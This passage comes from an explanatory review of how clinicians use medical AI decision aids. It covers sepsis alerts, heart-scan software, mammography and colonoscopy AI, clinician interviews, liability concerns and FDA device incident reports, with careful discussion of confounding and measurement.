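The likely reason is that the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients, while at Pipeline they saw 90 of 675. In a hypothetical example, AI cuts failures from 4% to 3% at one clinic and from 1% to 0.75% at another. If officers with AI see 1,000 patients at the first clinic and 100 at the second, and officers without AI see the reverse, the overall failure rate is 2.8% with AI and 1.3% without it, even though AI helped at both clinics. Adjusting for clinic corrects this kind of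 imbalance.

The estimates for individual clinics favoured AI at 14 of the 16, but this is weaker evidence of a consistent benefit than it appears, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The estimated variation in the effect between clinics was low (a standard deviation of 0.22 on the logarithmic scale), which would put most clinics' true odds ratios between about 0.5 and 1.2. But the data are also compatible with a standard deviation of 0.67, which would widen that range to between 0.2 and 2.8. AI could therefore have helped greatly at one clinic and done harm at another without the trial detecting it.

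Agweyu and colleagues did not report results for individual clinical officers. Treatment failures would have been a poor basis for comparing officers because there were only 196, an average of fewer than two per officer. Documentation would be more promising, since every visit produces notes that a physician can rate. With enough rated notes per officer, researchers could compare how much officers varied within each group and learn whether AI had made care more uniform.

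### Why better decisions did not reduce treatment failures

Physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Notes from the AI group had 74% greater odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis and 71% greater odds for the treatment plan. Several factors could explain why these gains came without a clear effect on treatment failure, and more than one may apply.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, or ten fewer per 1,000 patients. In the 2025 study, clinicians with AI made about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. The same reduction in the trial would have prevented ten failures per 1,000 only if about one in seven of the avoided errors would have led to a failure. That is a lot to expect, because most patients in primary care recover even after a mistake. The trial's estimate was five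 fewer failures per 1,000, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

The notes may also have improved more than the care. AI Consult prompts clinicians to document more fully, and a fuller note can make the same decision look better justified. The researchers found no significant improvement in specific decisions about the use of antibiotics for fever, the use of malaria drugs, or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, though some of these groups were small. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, so the tool probably changed some prescriptions.

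Treatment failure is also an imperfect measure of good treatment. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). A patient who wanted an antibiotic and did not get one may go to another clinic even though the clinician was right not to prescribe it. Fourteen days is also too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure.

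The AI had some influence on the comparison group too. Penda's clinicians had been able to use the first version for most of 2024, and some officers in the comparison group may have used the second version only weeks earlier. Penda also audited care regularly, which left less room for improvement than at an ordinary clinic.

Finally, clinicians often did not fully follow the AI's advice, and the physicians who reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial seldom considered this justified. The reviewers judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. They considered the clinician's response justified in 180 of the 195 cases where the clinician followed the advice fully, 86 of the 573 where the clinician followed it partly and 18 of the 232 where the clinician did not follow it.

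The trial added no incentives to use the tool, unlike the 2025 study, which used coaching and personal rankings. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that uneven engagement may have weakened the effect on patients. They did not compare the tool with and without coaching, so nobody yet knows whether better responses to the same alerts would have prevented more treatment failures.

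## Usage records from hospitals and screening programmes

Trials like Penda's last a few months and include only the clinicians whom researchers enrol. In everyday use, hospital software records each alert and the clicks that follow it, so researchers can use these logs to study thousands of clinicians treating real patients at all hours. But the clinicians who respond most, and their patients, may differ from the rest, as with Mayo's high and low adopters.

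### What usage logs capture

A typical log contains the time of each alert, the patient's identity, who opened the alert and which button they pressed. Researchers can link the log to the health record to see what clinicians ordered afterwards, but they cannot see what happened outside the tool. A doctor who notices an alert and goes straight to the patient without opening the tool may look the same in the log as one who ignored the alert. The log also omits patients with sepsis who never triggered an alert.

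Researchers have to decide which responses to an alert count as adoption. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (2026), which covers 96 kinds of electronic alert, counted only meaningful actions, such as placing an order or documenting a diagnosis. It did not count acknowledging, postponing or dismissing an alert. Shrestha, Del Vecchio and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Diagnosis Alerts to Enhance Problem List Completeness*, studied alerts that suggested diagnoses for a patient's record at one academic and one community hospital. Clinicians accepted 9.87% of 20,577 alerts. Neither study describes its alerts as AI, but researchers studying AI alerts also have to define adoption.

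Click records also don't show why clinicians act on an alert or ignore it. In *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (2026), clinicians acted on fewer than 1% of a set of non-AI alerts about stopping medicines, but they left written comments on 3.7%. Some complained that the alert appeared at the wrong point in their work. Each additional alert in the same visit roughly halved the odds that the clinician would act.

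### Sepsis alerts at five Johns Hopkins hospitals

Johns Hopkins, a US health system, has published an unusually detailed analysis of how its staff responded to AI alerts. Its Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) uses machine learning to look for early signs of sepsis in health records. Two academic and three community hospitals activated it one after another between April 2018 and May 2019. An alert appears as an icon in the clinician's patient list and does not interrupt other work. Clinicians who click on it can read why the system flagged the patient and then record whether they believe the patient currently has sepsis.

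In *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) analysed the logs up to March 2020. The system screened 469,419 patient encounters in that time.

| Stage | Patient encounters | Share of those with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| The system raised an alert | 31,591 | 100% |
| A clinician evaluated it within one hour | 16,768 | 53% |
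| A clinician evaluated it within three hours | 22,982 | 73% |
| A clinician evaluated it at any time | 28,243 | 89% |
| A clinician confirmed sepsis | 10,644 | 34% |

Henry and colleagues counted any evaluation of an alert as adoption, because the alert was meant to make someone check the patient for sepsis. That is reasonable, but a doctor who dismissed every alert would count as adopting it every time. If adoption meant agreeing with the alert, the rate would be 34% instead of 89%.

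The researchers later applied a set of criteria to the health records and identified sepsis in 9,805 encounters. TREWS had raised an alert in 82% of them. The other 1,772 had no alert, so there was no response to study. When clinicians evaluated an alert for a patient with sepsis, they confirmed it 71% of the time. Judging from the totals, they also confirmed about a quarter of the alerts for patients who did not meet the criteria, and these made up nearly half of all confirmations. Some of these confirmations may have been over-reliance, but others may have been correct, because criteria based on health records can miss real cases, and a patient who gets antibiotics early may never develop the organ failure that the criteria require.

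Henry and colleagues studied who responded promptly to alerts for 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within the next 24 hours. Clinicians evaluated 3,035 of these alerts within three hours. After adjustment for other factors, a timely evaluation was 22% more likely from emergency department staff than from staff on inpatient wards, and 22% more likely from clinicians who had recently used the tool than from those who had not. Clinicians were more likely to evaluate an alert in time if it came between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m., and less likely if their unit had seen many other alerts in the previous day. The patient's condition made no significant difference, though being over 70 did.

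Characteristics of the clinician therefore had the strongest association with a timely evaluation, but the study measured only two of them, and neither is a fixed trait. Emergency staff may respond more because they use the electronic record constantly, because US quality rules emphasise prompt sepsis treatment in emergency departments, or because most first alerts appear there and give them practice. Recent use may build familiarity, or clinicians who evaluated the last alert may already tend to evaluate alerts. Extra practice for reluctant clinicians would help only if familiarity is part of the cause. Researchers also interviewed 20 TREWS users for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, because usage records don't show what users think of a system.

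A separate analysis of dismissals covered 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alerts had a timely evaluation and who went on to have a substantial course of antibiotics, usually at least four days. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts, or 29%. They were more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient was younger, lacked typical symptoms or was more severely ill. Dismissals were also more likely between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m., even after adjustment for the patient's condition. Henry and colleagues suggest that emergency departments are busiest in the evening, when dismissing an alert may seem quicker than completing the sepsis page.

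Not all of the 712 dismissals were mistakes. The tool prompted clinicians to judge whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and some patients may have developed it hours later. But a patient's chance of a correct evaluation should not depend on the time of day, so the difference between shifts looks like unwarranted variation, unless evening and night patients differed in ways the health record did not capture.

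Two of the researchers and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to income from a licence agreement with the company Bayesian Health.

### Whether quick confirmation helped patients

Among patients with sepsis, the adjusted median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter (confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or did not evaluate it in time. This comparison does not show that a hospital could save nearly two hours by getting doctors to confirm alerts faster.

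Doctors confirm an alert and order antibiotics because they believe the patient has sepsis. The comparison group included doctors who believed the opposite, so those who confirmed alerts would order antibiotics sooner whatever the alert contributed. Henry and colleagues also compared patients whose alerts were evaluated promptly, even if they were then dismissed, with patients whose alerts were not. That difference was smaller, at 1.12 hours, and is probably a better guide to the value of getting someone's attention.

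The order of events is also uncertain. The analysis excluded patients who had an antibiotic order before the alert, but not those who had one before the confirmation. A doctor could order antibiotics ten minutes after the alert for reasons unrelated to it, then confirm the alert on the TREWS page two hours later. The analysis would count her as having confirmed quickly and then treated quickly.

Patients whose alerts are confirmed in time may also differ from the rest. In a hypothetical hospital where alerts have no effect, 60 patients have obvious sepsis and get antibiotics after one hour, while 40 have unclear symptoms and get them after four. Clinicians confirm alerts in time for 48 of the obvious cases and 12 of the unclear ones. Patients with timely confirmation wait 1.6 hours on average and the others wait 3.1, but the alerts cause none of this 1.5-hour difference. Henry and colleagues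 adjusted for symptoms, severity and long-term illness, but this removes the bias only to the extent that the health record distinguishes obvious cases from unclear ones.

Other features of the study could make the benefit look too small. A doctor who acted on an alert without opening the tool would count as a non-user, which shrinks the difference between users and non-users. The study also left out patients who waited more than 24 hours for antibiotics, and such long delays may have been more common when nobody confirmed the alert.

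The same cautions apply to the companion study of patient outcomes, which Adams, Henry and colleagues published in 2022. It was an observational study, although Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, calls it a trial that showed reduced sepsis mortality and shorter organ failure. It compared patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts they did not confirm in that time. Clinicians tended to dismiss alerts for severely ill patients, who were already more likely to die. Unless the adjustment fully captured how ill patients were, some of the difference in deaths would remain even if confirmation had no effect.

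Because hospitals introduced TREWS at different times, researchers could make a better comparison between all sepsis patients at hospitals that had activated the system and all those at hospitals still waiting for it, whether or not anyone responded to the alerts. Individual doctors' choices would then no longer determine which group a patient was in, though the comparison would still be weaker than a randomised trial because the hospitals did not start in a random order.

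### Accuracy and response at different hospitals

When staff at one hospital confirm more alerts than staff at another, either the staff or the alerts may be different. Let p be the share of alerts that are correct, c the chance that staff confirm a correct alert, and f the chance that they confirm a false one. Then

share of alerts confirmed = p·c + (1 − p)·f.

The TREWS figures suggest that staff confirm about 71% of correct alerts (c) and 25% of false ones (f). Suppose staff at two hospitals confirm alerts at these rates, but 13% of alerts are correct at one hospital and 26% at the other, as Wong and colleagues found for the Epic model in Michigan and Oregon. Staff would confirm 31% of all alerts at the first hospital and 37% at the second. If staff at the first hospital instead confirmed 32% of false alerts, both hospitals would confirm 37% of all alerts, and comparing these overall rates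 would not reveal the extra unnecessary treatment at the first.

Published AUROC values for the first version of the Epic model ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, a wider range than for the second version, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023) compared nine hospitals in one network. The data covered more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model was less accurate at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A doctor at one of those hospitals may have good reason to trust the alerts less than a colleague elsewhere does.

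Some of the published variation may come from how researchers define sepsis. The model that Dutta and colleagues tested had an AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition. That range is almost as wide as the one Wong and colleagues found between four health systems that all used the same definition.

How staff respond to alerts can change a model's measured accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of organ dysfunction. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a borderline patient, the alert is more likely to count as correct, but the same alert would count as a false alarm at a hospital where staff ignore it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but they found that sepsis rates stayed close to their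 historical levels after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably not large.

Equally accurate alerts can also differ in how much new information they give staff. In Michigan, among patients the Epic model correctly flagged, the alert came a median of 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, compared with 1.4 hours at Emory. An Emory doctor who closes an alert may already be about to order the tests. At some hospitals, dedicated staff filter alerts first, which changes whose responses appear in the logs.

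Software sometimes filters alerts before clinicians review them. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (2026) covers 445 patients at several sites who had implanted heart monitors, nearly all because of fainting. After the sites switched on an AI filter, the number of alerts that clinicians reviewed fell by 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509. But the AI suppressed only 1,007 alerts. Without the filter, clinicians would have had 3,516 to review, 745 fewer than before, so more than two-fifths of the fall had some other cause. The size of the fall varied between sites, and this variation may therefore reflect changes in their patients or monitor settings as well as the AI.

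### England's heart-scan programme

In a national programme in England, hospitals differed most in whether they used the AI at all. NHS England paid for hospitals to use software from HeartFlow, a US company, for patients with chest pain. The software uses AI to outline the heart's arteries on a CT scan, then simulates blood flow to estimate whether a narrowing is restricting it. A value of 0.80 or below counts as positive. The result helps a doctor decide whether the patient needs an invasive angiogram, which means threading a tube into the arteries.

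Fairbairn, Mullen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes*, report that 54 sites were using the software by the end of the programme. That was 44% of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, although the software was free to them. Half of the sites started within 4.7 months of receiving funding, but some took up to three years to set up the computer systems and data agreements. A patient's scan could therefore have gone without AI analysis because the hospital had not yet completed its data agreements.

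Outcome data came from only 27 hospitals, and each had to have analysed more than 50 scans in its first year to be included. This rule excluded the hospitals that used the software least, so the results come from sites where adoption went fairly well. HeartFlow staff co-wrote the paper.

The researchers compared 35,688 patients who had a scan before the software arrived with 54,865 who had one after. Doctors sent only about 14% of the later scans for AI analysis, but the comparison includes all patients, so the doctors' choice of scans does not bias it as choices about alerts bias the TREWS results. Within two years, 16.0% of the earlier patients and 14.9% of the later ones had an invasive angiogram. Angiograms that led to no procedure to restore blood flow fell from 8.7% to 7.3%. Deaths did not differ after adjustment.

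The results for heart attacks are less reassuring, with an adjusted risk 18% higher after the software was introduced (confidence interval 5% to 34%). The difference was not significant without adjustment or when the researchers matched similar patients from the two periods. The later patients also spent more of their follow-up in the COVID-19 pandemic, when heart attacks became more common. The study cannot rule out harm from the AI, but its before-and-after comparison is a poor way to detect such harm because it spans the pandemic.

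Doctors did not always follow the AI. Of the patients with a positive result, 55% had an angiogram, compared with 11% of those with a negative one. Fairbairn and colleagues see this as good judgement, since the narrowed vessel may be small or medicines may already have relieved the pain. That is plausible, but the records do not show why the other 45% had no angiogram. Of the 299 patients who had an angiogram despite a negative result, 79 then had a procedure to restore blood flow. This suggests that some overrides were useful, though having the procedure does not prove that a patient needed it.

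Fairbairn and colleagues also compared each hospital's first 75 AI analyses with its later ones. The share of positive results rose from 55% to 60%, while the share of patients who had an angiogram stayed at about 24%. Further heart tests fell from 220.5 to 183.2 per 1,000 patients. The researchers infer that doctors got better at choosing which scans to send and relied less on extra tests. But the later analyses were closer to the pandemic, which may have made extra tests harder to get. The figures are also for whole hospitals, so the changes could reflect improvement by every doctor or a few keen doctors sending more of the scans.

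### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

In a German breast-screening study called PRAIM, radiologists' choices would have distorted a simple comparison even more. Women aged 50 to 69 had mammograms at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and they could open it in a viewer with AI support or in their usual software. According to *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, 260,739 of the 463,094 women were in the AI group. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, 17.6% more than in the comparison group, which implies about one extra cancer per 1,000. They also recalled fewer women for further tests.

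The study's main paper, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, explains how the choice of viewer complicated the analysis. The AI tagged some mammograms as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before choosing a viewer. Some read all the mammograms tagged normal in the AI viewer, which could present them one after another for quick reading, then switched to the usual software for the rest. They switched because radiologists met to discuss suspicious images and could not easily display marks made in different viewers together, so it was easier to use the same software as their colleagues.

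A simple comparison of the two groups would then be badly misleading. In this hypothetical example, AI makes no difference to detection.

| AI tag | Cancers found, AI viewer | Cancers found, usual software |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 in 5,000 women (1.0 per 1,000) | 1 in 1,000 women (1.0 per 1,000) |
| Not normal | 25 in 2,000 women (12.5 per 1,000) | 25 in 2,000 women (12.5 per 1,000) |
| All women | 30 in 7,000 women (4.3 per 1,000) | 26 in 3,000 women (8.7 per 1,000) |

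The AI viewer appears to halve the detection rate because radiologists used it mostly for women who were unlikely to have cancer. The same habit would make the AI viewer appear to lower the recall rate, since radiologists recall few women whose mammograms look normal. Comparing women with the same tag removes both distortions.

The researchers changed their analysis plan when they learned of the habit in feedback sessions with radiologists and the AI company. A log could record that a radiologist had switched viewers, but not that she had done so to make a meeting easier.

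Adjusting for the tag cannot remove every difference between the groups, because some radiologists may have switched viewers for reasons that nobody recorded. The comparison group also had some exposure to AI. Radiologists who opened a mammogram in the usual software could already have seen that the AI had not tagged it as normal. If that made them search more carefully, the study would underestimate the effect of AI on detection. The 17.6% figure is therefore an estimate of what happened when radiologists could use AI as they chose, and a programme that required them to use it for every woman might get a different result.

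### Colonoscopy with AI, and without it afterwards

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths that might become cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the procedure. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma, a common growth of this kind.

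The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) reports that trials and pooled analyses have generally found higher detection with AI. It also reports that doctors using AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps. Removing these adds laboratory costs and may worry patients without preventing cancer. Nobody yet knows whether finding more small growths will reduce deaths from bowel cancer.

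Tests of the software in ordinary clinical practice have given less consistent results. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* (2024), a randomised trial, found no significant improvement in adenoma detection. Experienced doctors had a detection rate of 43% without AI and 44% with it. In an Italian trial with a similar design, the rate rose from 40% to 54%. The starting rates were almost the same, so a lack of room for improvement cannot by itself explain the difference. Less experienced doctors in the 2024 trial had a rate of 27% without AI and 42% with it, but there were too few procedures to rule out chance. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) argues that the software's value depends on the doctor's expertise and starting performance, which is plausible but hard to confirm from groups this small.

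Software that performs well in trials may not help in routine use. Fairbairn and colleagues note that an earlier generation of detection software for breast screening made readers more accurate in trials, but in practice it lowered specificity and brought no benefit.

Routine use may also change how well doctors work when the AI is absent. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

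The fall could mean that the doctors had become used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them. If so, patients would be at risk whenever the software failed or a doctor moved to a hospital without it. But each period lasted only three months, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The mix of doctors doing the unaided procedures may also have changed. If one group of doctors detects adenomas in 35% of procedures and another in 15%, the overall rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4% when the first group's share of the procedures drops from 67% to 37%, with no loss of skill in either group.

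The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since taken up the question in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial that includes doctors with different levels of experience.

Even with complete logs, it would be hard to identify which doctors had lost skill. The 19 doctors in the Polish study averaged about 42 unaided procedures each before the AI was introduced and 34 after. With a detection rate of around 25%, the change in one doctor's rate would have a standard error of about ten percentage points, well above the average fall of six points. A doctor whose rate dropped by 15 points might have become careless or had an unlucky three months, and a hospital would need a much longer record of her unaided work to tell which.

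## Interviews, surveys and incident reports

Usage logs don't show why a doctor dismissed an alert, so researchers have to ask clinicians or watch them work to find out. But clinicians can be wrong about their own reasons, and they may take more care when someone is watching. Incident reports instead describe cases in which a device harmed a patient or could have done so.

### Three departments in one hospital

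Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, followed 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital for ten months from January 2019. They spent more than 500 hours observing, documented over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. The chest department looked for lung cancer on CT scans, the breast department read mammograms, and the children's department estimated bone maturity from hand X-rays.

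Each department had its own AI tool. All three tools used neural networks, had good published results and gave no reasons for their outputs. The radiologists formed their own opinion first and then displayed the AI output, which differed from their opinion in most cases.

Everyone in all three departments clicked to see the AI output, so a usage log would have shown near-universal adoption, but the departments responded to the output very differently. Chest radiologists went back to the scan and examined each spot the AI had marked. When the AI marked three possible nodules that one of them had not noted himself, he accepted two and rejected the third. Another phoned a technician when the AI output failed to load, and was reluctant to finish the case without it. Breast radiologists usually glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. Overall, radiologists in the breast and bone departments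 either ignored the AI output or accepted it without much thought.

Neither seniority nor attitudes to AI, which were similar across the departments, explained the difference. Lebovitz and colleagues attribute it to whether radiologists worked to relate the AI's output to their own reading. The kind of image probably made this easier for some radiologists than for others. A chest radiologist can scroll through thin slices of a CT scan and see whether a white spot continues as a blood vessel or stops abruptly, as a nodule does. For a breast radiologist, the harder question is often whether a visible abnormality is malignant, and a mark on the image does not help her decide. The bone tool gave an age without indicating which bones it had relied on.

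Time also mattered. Breast radiologists saw over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. An extra minute per patient to check the AI's marks would have added more than an hour and a half to the working day. Chest radiologists were also overstretched, but they had seen their tool find nodules they had missed and thought the extra time was worthwhile. The breast radiologists, by contrast, had spent years looking at marks on scars and harmless calcium deposits.

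The study cannot separate these explanations because it covered only three departments, which differed in task, tool and workload. The breast tool may have been less useful, in which case dismissing its marks was sensible. Nobody could check this because the radiologists lacked full information on what later happened to their patients.

The breast radiologists also felt unable to act on the AI's reassurance. One explained that if an area worried them, they could not cancel a biopsy just because the AI had not marked it. The AI could therefore add to their work but seldom reduce it.

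### What users of a sepsis alert said

Clinicians can check a sepsis alert at the bedside. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 13 physicians and seven nurses who used TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system. All worked at the same 285-bed community hospital and had used the system for at least six months. The interviews took place between October 2018 and April 2019.

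None of the 20 clinicians fully understood the machine learning behind the alerts, and some wrongly believed that the system only compared measurements with fixed limits. This did not seem to put them off. They cared more about whether they could confirm an alert by looking at the patient. After feedback from clinicians, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. This gave staff something to verify but shortened the warning time that makes a prediction useful.

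The software also starred the measurements that most influenced each alert, but clinicians had little time to explore such features. They trusted the software mostly for other reasons, such as a department head's endorsement, published studies or their own experience with earlier patients.

The interviewers asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on an alert before a patient had obvious symptoms. Some wanted evidence from a clinical trial. Others said it would take a case in which someone dismissed the alert and the patient turned out to have sepsis.

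If doctors learn in this second way, chance alone will make them differ. If one in 20 dismissed alerts concerns a patient who later turns out to have sepsis, then after 20 dismissals about 64% of doctors will have had at least one such patient and the rest will have had none. Two equally careful doctors could then give the next alert very different weight.

The physicians said that an alert might make them consider another diagnosis but did not sway them. But in the Johns Hopkins logs, responses varied with the time of day and the number of recent alerts on the unit, neither of which is a clinical reason to dismiss an alert. The two findings do not strictly conflict, because the logs covered five hospitals and a longer period. Still, a doctor who dismisses more alerts on busy evenings may not realize it. The interviewees were also volunteers, and the research team included developers of TREWS,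 so the interviews may have missed clinicians who disliked the system.

Research on trust in AI often depends on such self-descriptions. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 explicitly measured trust, and 41 of those did so mainly by asking people to report their own trust.

### Seniority, earlier software and training

For *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 professionals involved in cancer care and one developer of medical AI. A few had noticed colleagues accepting the AI's answer instead of their own, or clicking past it because checking took longer. One thought younger staff were more prone to this. Participants tended to say that they themselves would not trust an AI blindly. Over-reliance is probably easier to see in a colleague than in oneself, so interviews are a poor way to measure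 how common it is.

Health Education England expected less experienced clinicians to rely more on AI, partly because some experts said in interviews that its suggestions were at best equal to their own judgement. Lebovitz and colleagues found no such divide, but everyone they studied was a qualified radiologist or a senior fellow with a job offer, so even the most junior had far more training than a new doctor.

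Experienced clinicians' scepticism may come partly from earlier software. Health Education England notes that older computerised tools often performed badly and made extra work, which left some experienced clinicians wary of new ones. At the TREWS hospital, a poor earlier sepsis alert had the opposite effect. It kept prompting physicians to repeat a blood test even after they had ruled out sepsis, and all 20 interviewees preferred TREWS.

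The way a hospital introduces a tool can also have a lasting effect on how clinicians see it. Khumalo and Alaqra describe radiologists who resisted an AI product because nobody had told them about it early enough, although other institutions had accepted the same product.

Clinicians' responses can also change with use. Some participants described colleagues who were anxious about the AI at first and later felt uneasy about any scan it had not reviewed.

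Participants said training usually lasted an hour or two, and some staff were too busy to attend. Some tools came with no training because the hospital considered them easy enough to use. Some organisations gave no clear guidance on which AI tools to use or how to use them, so staff experimented on their own. Participants also complained about having to revalidate the same tool in different cities within one region, although they accepted that results from one place might not apply in another.

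Nineteen interviews cannot show how common any of this is. The US hospital survey cited in the opening section confirms that local testing is uneven, but it relied on self-reports and may count a quick check the same as a thorough one. When a hospital has no local results to share, its staff have to judge the tool from the cases they happen to remember.

### Fear of blame

Clinicians may also follow or reject an AI output because of what could happen to them if they are wrong. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on simulated consultations in the UK, in which clinicians advised actors playing patients on whether to start insulin or have a caesarean section. Some consultations had no AI, and in others a mock AI tool gave information or a recommendation. When asked afterwards who would be liable if the patient came to harm, clinicians repeatedly said that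 they themselves would be.

Lawton and colleagues believe the clinicians are right about current UK law. They use the term "liability sink" for a person who absorbs the blame for an error that a system's designers helped to cause. They argue that rejecting a recommendation is especially risky, because a lawyer could ask the clinician to justify the rejection in court. But following a recommendation offers little protection, since the clinician is still responsible for the decision. The MPS Foundation, which funded the work, belongs to an organisation that defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in how the law divides liability.

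These two fears push clinicians in opposite directions. Suppose a doctor must either follow or override a recommendation, and only one choice is right. She thinks the AI is right with probability p. She expects blame F if she follows it and is wrong, and blame R if she rejects it and is wrong. Following it exposes her to less expected blame when

p > F / (F + R).

If a doctor fears blame for following wrong AI advice as much as blame for rejecting correct advice, she will follow the AI whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong. If she thinks wrongly rejecting advice would bring three times as much blame as wrongly following it, she will follow advice that she considers only 26% likely to be right. If she thinks wrongly following it would bring three times as much blame, she will want to be more than 75% sure. Two doctors who both put the chance at 40% could therefore treat the same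 patient differently because they see their legal risks differently.

Nobody has measured F and R, and real doctors also care about the patient. The evidence for this mechanism comes mostly from interviews with clinicians. Strong and colleagues found that studies often discussed accountability but rarely tested its effects. Clinicians also differ in their beliefs about responsibility. Lawton and colleagues cite a 2024 Alan Turing Institute survey in which only 30% of clinicians clearly understood who would be responsible for a wrong decision made with AI. In the cancer-care interviews, several participants firmly placed responsibility on the clinician and did not see this as much of an obstacle. Differences in the questions may explain some of this, because a doctor can be sure that people would blame her without knowing what the law says.

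### How an event reaches a database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and healthcare facilities must report when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could contribute to such harm if they happened again. Clinicians and patients can report voluntarily.

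In the UK, manufacturers must report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, and staff or patients can report device problems through its Yellow Card scheme. Staff in England record safety events of all kinds in a separate national service, Learn from Patient Safety Events.

An error in responding to AI can easily go unreported to any of these systems. Suppose a radiologist clears a mammogram partly because the AI has marked nothing, and the woman learns a year later that she has cancer. Someone has to look at the old image again, decide that the cancer was visible, find out what the AI showed and consider whether it influenced the radiologist. If nobody takes the last two steps, the hospital may record a delayed diagnosis and never mention the AI. Some software, such as a general-purpose chatbot, may not count as a medical device, in which case its maker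 would have no duty to report.

### Device problems and problems of use

*From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 MAUDE reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm. Australian researchers published the analysis in 2023, and it covered 25 devices and the period from January 2015 to October 2021. The researchers read each report and decided whether the main cause was the device or how someone had used it.

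| Main cause | Reports | Reports that described harm |
|---|---|---|
| Device problem | 248 | 33 (13%) |
| Problem of use | 18 | 10 (56%) |

Problems with how devices were used were about four times as likely to involve harm (relative risk 4.2, confidence interval 2.5 to 7). They included wrong settings, incorrectly positioned patients, and using a device for something it could not do.

A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, and many of the device problems were mechanical, such as a scanner arm that moved unexpectedly or a scan that stopped halfway. Of the 43 reports of harm, 23 involved extra exposure to X-rays, often because staff had to repeat a scan. The researchers identified an error in the algorithm as the main cause in only 25 reports. The reports therefore don't show that AI causes 93% of incidents and its users cause 7%.

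The fourfold difference is also less certain than the confidence interval suggests, because harmless mistakes by users may seldom reach the database. A manufacturer has to report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, but a nurse who enters a wrong setting and corrects it has little reason to tell the FDA. If 57 harmless problems of use had gone unreported, and no device problems had, the true figure would be ten harmful events out of 75, or 13%, the same as for device problems.

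The reports are also one-sided, because manufacturers wrote 241 of them. In some, the manufacturer blamed the user and stated that the device had worked as designed. Conversely, user errors can be labelled as malfunctions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Cohen, 2025) describes a blood glucose monitor with 275 reported events. Of these, 231 were labelled as malfunctions in the database, but many were due to user error. In one case, the person had used expired test strips.

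### Why the reports cannot give a rate

Later analyses of the database are broader but no clearer about how often AI harms patients. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covered 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. The AI had possibly contributed to 108 of them, and another 148 contained too little information to tell. Even if AI did contribute to all 108, the true share could be anywhere from 25% to 60% of the reports, depending on the other 148.

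Another analysis found 489 adverse events among FDA-cleared AI devices, including 30 injuries and one death. All of them involved 36 devices, about 5% of those studied. The other 95% may have been safe, rarely used or poorly monitored. Cohen examined reports for about 950 devices approved between 2010 and 2023 and judges the current system insufficient for assessing their safety.

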